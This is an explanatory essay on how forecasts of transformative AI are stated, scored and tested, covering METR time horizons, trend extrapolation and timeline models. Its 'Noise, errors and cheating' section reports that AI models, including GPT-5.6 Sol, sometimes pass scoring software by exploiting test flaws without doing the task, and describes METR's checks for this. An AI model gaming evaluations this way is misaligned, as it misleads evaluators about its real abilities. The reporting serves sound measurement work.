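# How confident forecasts of transformative AI are evaluated

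## What a timeline forecast claims and how it can be tested

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or have a stated effect on society. AI researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters all make them, by methods that run from questionnaires to mathematical models to plain intuition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the methods for RAND, an American research organisation. They found that over about five years expert estimates had moved from mid-century toward the near term, and that the methods behind them were still immature. (Language models drafted most of the review, with the researchers directing and checking.)

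By the autumn of 2026, some forecast dates were very close. On 31 August, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In October, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that human-level AI could be two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, released new estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

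Others think the whole discussion is misconceived. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, told the newspaper *Libération* in an October interview that superintelligence was a science-fiction term and that its dominance of public debate was doing real harm (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

These statements contradict each other less neatly than they seem to, because they are about different things.

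### The targets

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Modellers often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI's charter defines it in nearly the same words. This definition doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them make up "most".

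High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey defined it less strictly, as machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and Sarma and colleagues give both definitions under the same label. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

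A machine that did 60% of paid work as well as the average worker would count as AGI but not as HLMI, and it would fall far short of superintelligence. Whether it was transformative would depend on how people used it, because that definition concerns effects, not abilities. Conversely, a system that excelled at scientific research but did most other jobs poorly might transform the economy without qualifying as AGI.

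Forecasters also define their own milestones, and Lifland and colleagues use two. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they think TED-AI could follow by the end of that year.

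Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from the first milestone to the second. The evidence that most influenced the AI Futures group was a report on how fast one company, Anthropic, was speeding up its own AI research, which bears on the first milestone. People with long timelines mostly doubt the second, because they expect the need to collect data in fields outside AI research to slow progress. The report has no evidence on that question, so a reader could accept everything in it and still expect superintelligence to be decades away.

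When nobody defines the target of a forecast, people can disagree about whether it has been reached, as happened in November 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic announced that, working with the company's AI model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered it. Elon Musk responded, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," in a post reproduced in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk's post named no model and gave no specific evidence.

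Even a correct proof would fall well short of "nearly all cognitive work". But LeCun's counterexamples, driving and robotics, are partly physical, and Musk's August prediction explicitly excluded anything that requires "shaping atoms", so the two men were arguing about different kinds of AI. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that there is no agreed threshold for either AGI or superintelligence. Without one, both men can still be right by their own definitions.

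### Capability, deployment, transformation

Two people can agree on the definition, and on the technology, and still name dates decades apart. Sarma and colleagues explain this with three stages:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Deployment:** firms have built that ability into widely used products and workflows.
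- **Societal transformation:** AI begins to shift productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and on a large scale.

In their example, a computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be correct, because firms, laws and working habits could take fifteen years to adapt to AGI. The computer scientist's prediction doesn't cover that delay.

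The expected gap between AGI and transformation depends on which earlier technology a forecaster uses as a guide. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 would therefore expect transformation between about 2050 and 2070 if electrification is the guide, but might expect it in 2032 if cloud software is. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout, which would both favor a shorter gap. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it counts people who tried a product (deployment) and not changes in output or employment (transformation).

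Richard Hanania, a political writer, makes much the same distinction between predicting that AI will improve very fast and predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks the first prediction has clearly come true, and that this makes the absence of the expected economic growth and job losses more puzzling.

The largest gap of this sort is in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap may be the time it takes to deploy a technology, and part may be only an effect of the question's wording. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

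### Probabilities, bare dates and inevitability

Timeline claims take roughly three forms. A forecaster can attach a probability to a date, name a date without a probability, or call the outcome inevitable.

The AI Futures forecast gives a probability that TED-AI will exist by the start of 2028, so people can check then whether it does and score the forecast. The companion forecast about the AI researcher applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies do slow down that much, the forecast becomes void rather than wrong, and somebody will have to judge how much slowing counts as substantial.

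Musk's August post gives a date but not how sure he was of it, so observers can mark it right or wrong but can't tell how wrong. In April 2024 he had guessed that AI smarter than any one human would arrive "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, counts that as a miss and says that Musk has just pushed the date back by two years. That judgment is a little hasty, since being smarter than any one human is not quite the same target as doing everything digital at a superhuman level. Such loosely defined targets are one reason it is hard to hold anyone to a bare date.

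Hedging makes a forecast even harder to test. NDTV reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a conference in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. No outcome would contradict this forecast, because it is only about what could happen.

A claim of inevitability without a date can't be scored, because if superintelligence has not arrived by 2030, or by 2100, the believer can say that it is still on its way. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving", with no date or probability. Yet ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he called inevitability a form of "lazy thinking" within the industry and said that the present path could change. A forecast differs from a conviction in that it specifies what would count against it.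 Contrary evidence need not weaken a conviction, because the person holds it as a commitment or as part of who they are.

Denials should be sorted the same way. Jordan's "science fiction" gives no date or probability, so it is as hard to refute as a claim of inevitability. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) made a riskier claim in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, writing on 13 September that AI would not "launch" in the next six months. That claim has a deadline, in mid-March 2027, but no definition of "launch". Bryson adds that one could say superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years since people began to write.

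### Medians, most likely years and resolution criteria

The most informative timeline is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each year and a probability that the event never happens. Most people reduce it to a single year, commonly the median or the mode. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The mode is the year in which the forecaster thinks the event is most likely to happen.

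The most likely year and the median year can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 11% to 2029, 9% to 2030 and 8% to 2031, and spreads the other 44% thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, because the probabilities add up to 48% by the end of 2030 and 56% by the end of 2031. The forecaster also thinks there is an 85% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

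*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that the AI Futures group released in April 2025, depicts AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. The scenario was based on 2027 being the most likely year for AI to automate coding, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Many readers took it as a flat prediction, but the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, later wrote that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". His statement is consistent with 2027 being the most likely single year, though a title with a year in it was always likely to mislead.

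Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true, and good ones are hard to write. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is clear, but no company will ever face that choice in that form, so an outsider can only ask what a company would do. OpenAI asked its researchers a milder version of the question, and Tadepalli cites their estimate that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of an older model.

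Forecasting websites such as Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, instead write conditions that anyone can verify, but these conditions are narrower. Sarma and colleagues think that narrower conditions are easier to meet, and that this probably makes the sites' forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

### Scoring a forecast

Once an outcome is in, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. With $p$ for the stated probability and $o$ for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is

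$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who assigns a 90% probability to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one who assigns it 60% scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Someone with no idea can always say 50% and score 0.25, so a confident forecaster who turns out wrong can do more than three times as badly as someone who guesses. The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but announces $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$, so both exaggeration and false modesty make the expected score worse.

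A forecast that gives only a date has no probability $p$, so the scorer has to invent one. If Musk's 2027 prediction fails and he meant "will" as certainty, he scores 1, the worst possible score. If he meant about 60%, he scores 0.36.

The outcome can also help a reader decide between two forecasters. Suppose A gave an event a 90% chance, B gave it 20%, and it did not happen. A had given a 10% chance to the event not happening and B had given 80%, so the outcome favours B by 8 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies their prior odds by that ratio. Someone who had thought A four times as likely as B to have the better picture of AI should now think B twice as likely as A. If the event had happened, the ratio would have been 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, in A's favour.

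Forecasters whose probabilities are closer together are much harder to tell apart by results. The AI Futures range runs from 35% to 65%, so whatever happens before 2028, the probabilities its two ends imply for that outcome will differ by less than a factor of two.

### Testing a forecast of something that happens once

Forecasts of transformative AI are hard to test mainly because it will arrive once or not at all. A single Brier score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event given a sensible 20% chance still happens one time in five. People want to know whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A weather forecaster can check this against hundreds of days, but an AGI forecaster gets only one result, possibly decades later, and until then every test is indirect.

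One indirect test is the forecaster's record on other questions. The pooled Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on resolved questions, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

Another approach is to ask how similar cases turned out. The set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate is called a reference class, and AGI belongs to several. If AGI is classed with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, its large effects should take decades. Earlier predictions of AGI form a second class, and they have tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made, though the data on this are thin. Sceptical predictions form a third, and Hanania points to the many claims that AI would never do something it then did. The recent forecasts of AI company leaders form a fourth, and Todd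 (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges them only a little too optimistic over 18 months. The choice of class can determine the forecast before any other evidence is considered, so a forecaster who cites one should explain why it is more suitable than the others.

Forecasters can also predict quantities that can be checked sooner. The AI Futures model did this and performed badly. In the summer of 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant AI was speeding up progress by a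 factor of 1.7, said that their model had been wrong, and moved their forecast dates earlier.

This is a real test because a number was on record beforehand and the forecaster changed their view afterwards. But the result was less certain than a count of rainy days. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of it as help from AI does.

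## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

The simplest way to forecast a date from past progress is to plot the progress, fit a line and extend it. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call this the most common statistical forecasting technique, and their best example from AI is chess. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

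General ability has no rating scale like the one in chess, which covers both weak programs and world champions. Most AI tests don't stay useful long enough to show a trend. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a scale that lasts longer.

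### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using software and research tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours.

METR measures how long a task takes by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable times, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, using tools to do the work, and software checks the results.

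METR next fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each model, which relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length. With $t$ for the human time, $h$ for the model's horizon and $\beta$ for the steepness of the curve, it can be written

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

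The task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time (its 50% horizon) can be much longer than its 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The success curve implied by these figures is so shallow that it reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

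The 50% time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take people. It is often misread as the length of time an AI can work alone, but when AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running the model again after a failure often won't help.

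Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line, which means exponential growth, and the slope gives the doubling time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the values:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
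| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The model was still the newest entry in early October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

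### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, addresses saturation by combining scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so researchers can compare two models even if nobody has run them on the same tests, and harder benchmarks can take over as easier ones saturate. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

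ECI points mean little by themselves, so forecasters convert them into time horizons. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean a doubling every four months, and the earlier rate of about eight points a year would mean one every seven or eight months. METR's own figures are very similar, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the rule comes from the models in METR's sample.

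The conversion also lets people estimate horizons that are too long for METR's tasks to check. A chart by Benjamin Todd, which Naam reproduces, uses Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. That is about twice the length that METR could reliably measure in May.

### From a trend to a date

If a horizon of $H$ hours keeps doubling every $D$ months, the time until it reaches a target of $T$ hours is

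$$D \times \log_2(T/H)$$

The starting point is Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings.

The doubling time depends on which years go into the fit. A fit going back to 2019 gives roughly seven months, or 207 days in the calculation below, while METR (2026) got 89 days from models released since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

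| Doubling time | Work-month (3.8 doublings) | Work-year (7.4 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months: January 2027 | 22 months: December 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months: May 2027 | 30 months: August 2028 |
| 207 days | 26 months: April 2028 | 50 months: April 2030 |

The extrapolated trend reaches a work-year in December 2027 if the doubling time comes from the recent two-year window, and in April 2030 if it comes from the longer one. Only the doubling time differs. The recent window is the better choice if the old rate no longer describes AI development, but two years contain few models and may reflect a temporary burst. Readers can't tell from the plot which rate is right, because both lines pass through much the same recent points.

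The estimated trend also depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development), says that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress has not changed apart from one jump, at Mythos. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

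The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. Reaching a work-month from there takes 5.4 doublings, and reaching a work-year takes nine. With a four-month doubling time, that is about 22 and 36 months, instead of 15 and 30. Requiring 95% reliability would push the dates later still, and there is no agreed standard for how reliable AI must be.

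There is no agreed time horizon at which AI becomes AGI. Second Thoughts' 2025 *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that people were treating METR's study as confirmation of AGI within five years, when it provided little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. That criticism still holds, but the evidence against aggressive forecasts has held up poorly, because horizons have since grown nearly twice as fast as the study's trend of doubling every seven months.

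### Noise, errors and cheating

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. It has plenty of short tasks but few long ones. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for models of the time more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from over 20 hours to 10.4 hours.

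But the models improved faster than the suite did. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few difficult ones to establish its upper limit. At a four-month doubling time, models would reach a work-month in about five months if the true value were 66 hours, and in about 20 months if it were 5 hours. A trend fitted to many models is more stable than an extrapolation from one, but the newest models have the most influence on a trend fitted over a short period. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

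On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme estimates, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut adds about a third of a doubling to a forecast extrapolated from an affected model, which is one month at the fastest rate in the table and just over two at the slowest. That delay is small compared with the gap between windows. However, the 89-day doubling time was calculated before the correction, and lowering the newest points makes the trend line slightly less steep.

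Cheating is harder to correct for. A model can satisfy the scoring software without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task without cheating, and leaving them out removes data from a suite that already has few long tasks. METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it scored the cheating, and regarded none of them as robust.

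### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care METR took over its tasks but thinks that ranking them by human time was a basic mistake, because models have struggled with jobs that take a person seconds, such as circling the r's in "strawberry". However, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that human time strongly predicted whether models succeeded. Models from early 2025 completed almost every task that took people less than four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took over about four hours. This is good evidence for ranking METR's own tasks by human time, but it doesn't show that human time would predict success as well across everything people do, and a forecast of AGI needs something closer to that.

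Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks in the suite and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

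The leading models crossed the easy part of the scale in 2023 and 2024, between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth in those years came easily. Growth since then has been on a harder part of the scale. If anything, this makes the recent pace more impressive, and it doesn't support dismissing the acceleration as a quirk of the scale.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" therefore depend partly on the choice of measure. A forecaster could answer that only the date matters, so any measure will do as long as its curve continues. But they would then need a reason to expect the curve to continue, and without an interval scale, that reason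 can't be that AI improves at a constant rate.

### Clean tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge could do in two hours, and says somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

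Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these problems make the graph almost useless as evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He points out that no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He also accuses METR of timing a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

Defenders of the trend usually argue that a gap between tests and real work only delays the date. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though the time horizons differed, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI is ten times worse at some kind of work than at METR's tasks but improves at the same rate, it is 3.3 doublings behind, or 13 months with a doubling time of four months. Even a hundredfold gap is only 27 months, so the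 size of the gap matters much less than whether it is growing.

Naam argues that the gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and on real work is growing. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take staff about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap was predictable, because experts in a field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses as its standard. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

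The measured trend can depend on the success rate used to define the time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two success rates puts the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, at about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

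That fit is crude, with two points for each month, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that Naam and the people he criticises may both be right. On real research work, agents are getting better at long tasks about as fast as METR's trend predicts, but they still fail too often at short ones. Which matters more depends on the use. A researcher who can check results quickly gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that wants to replace the researcher needs reliability, which seems to be improving slowly.

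The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

METR has tried to measure open-ended research directly. One of its tests uses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and measures the budget up to which an AI is better value than a human. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that this budget ranged from $0 to $3,300 for six models. METR put the cost of human labour at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it called very uncertain. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of around 1% and 1.5%, and two older ones made no real progress.

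The November update includes another test of this kind, in which models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers grade them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is also an improvement, but there are too few grades to fit a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

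### How well technology trends extrapolate

Even if the measurements were perfect, it would still be unclear how far ahead a trend like this can be extended. Other technologies offer some evidence. The most relevant study is *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), by the economists J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond. They collected historical costs for 53 technologies and ran a backtest. For one past year after another, they fitted a trend to only the data available at the time and compared the forecast with what happened next.

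Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that costs fall at some average rate but each year also brings a random shock whose effect lasts. In the simplest version, where shocks in different years are independent, a forecaster who has estimated the rate from $m$ years of data and looks $\tau$ years ahead makes an error with variance

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

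where $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The $\tau$ comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from having estimated the rate slightly wrong, which does more damage the further ahead one looks. Farmer and Lafond found that errors across very different technologies followed the pattern that their model implied. Exponential trends were therefore useful for forecasting, with a margin of error that one could work out in advance.

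For an AI forecast four years ahead, the formula gives a variance of $12K^2$ with two years of data and $6.3K^2$ with seven, so the typical error is about 40% larger with the shorter window. This assumes that the underlying rate stayed the same throughout. If the rate changed in 2024, the older data are misleading and the shorter window may be the better choice.

The study also has limits as a guide to AI. It concerns the cost of products, not the abilities of software, and technologies with long cost records tend to be those that succeeded. Some trends also continued partly because companies worked to meet them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount how the semiconductor industry built Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, into its official roadmap after the law had predicted progress well.

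There is little evidence of this kind about AI itself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider most AI predictions not very effective and the chess forecast an exception. They suggest that the others failed because they aimed at vague targets, such as machine intelligence, instead of a number on an accepted scale.

A recent extrapolation underestimated progress in the time horizon of models that must answer at once, without writing out their reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters expected this horizon to exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra had nearly saturated their tasks, so the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour, but even eight minutes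 would have been ahead of the forecast.

### Plateaus and limits on inputs

Growth that looks exponential can be the early part of an S-curve that later flattens. METR declines to fit such a curve to its horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. It also tested a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises faster than an exponential, on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either. (Forecasters who expect the growth to accelerate generally have a theory of why, which belongs with the models built on these trends.)

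These are sound reasons for drawing the trend line METR draws, but they are much weaker evidence about where it ends. On a standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up. If horizons were heading for a ceiling of 120 hours, AI would never reach a work-month, yet a model at 12 hours would still be improving at 90% of the original rate. Nobody could detect that difference with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The best reply is that anyone who assumed in 2023 that horizons would level off at ten times GPT-4's four minutes would have been proved wrong within about two years, and the same assumption about o1's 40 minutes would have failed even sooner.

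A more specific argument for a slowdown concerns computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. Companies could increase spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The post therefore expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, although its median forecast for AGI was still only three years away.

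By late 2026 there was no sign of this slowdown, at least at Anthropic, where METR had found progress running at about twice its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months.

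METR was not confident about the obstacles, and said its understanding of them had changed several times during the investigation. It added that Anthropic's internal index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. It also said that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. Outsiders can't easily judge any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

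According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI helping with the research. If they are right, the recent doubling time will last only as long as those inputs keep growing at the recent pace, and anyone who extends it to 2028 or 2030 is also forecasting AI companies' budgets.

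## Timeline models built on trends

A timeline model calculates an arrival date from an explicit version of that budget forecast and whatever else its builder thinks will matter. Most inputs are uncertain, so the builder gives each one a range of values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. If AI reaches the target by 2030 in 40% of the runs, the model's probability for 2030 is 40%.

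Suppose a forecaster uses METR's trend to predict when AI will automate AI research. They think this will happen when AI's time horizon reaches either a work-month or a work-year, with equal probability, and they give 30% to a doubling time of 89 days, 40% to four months and 30% to 207 days. The six combinations produce dates between January 2027 and April 2030, with a 50% chance of automation before the end of 2027. Changing the weights on the doubling times to 10%, 40% and 50% lowers that chance to 30%, although the data are the same. Both versions give no chance that AI research will still need people in May 2030, because the forecaster didn't include the possibility that the trend stops.

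### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known early model in 2020, when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to estimate when somebody could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Epoch AI, in a review of timeline models, describes the ingredients:

1. The computation required. Nobody knows this for AI, so Cotra took reference points ("anchors") from biology. One is the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, and another is all the computation that evolution performed to produce the brain. Others start from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome and estimate how much training a model of that size would need.
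2. The price of computation, which falls as hardware improves.
3. The amount a developer is willing to spend on training.
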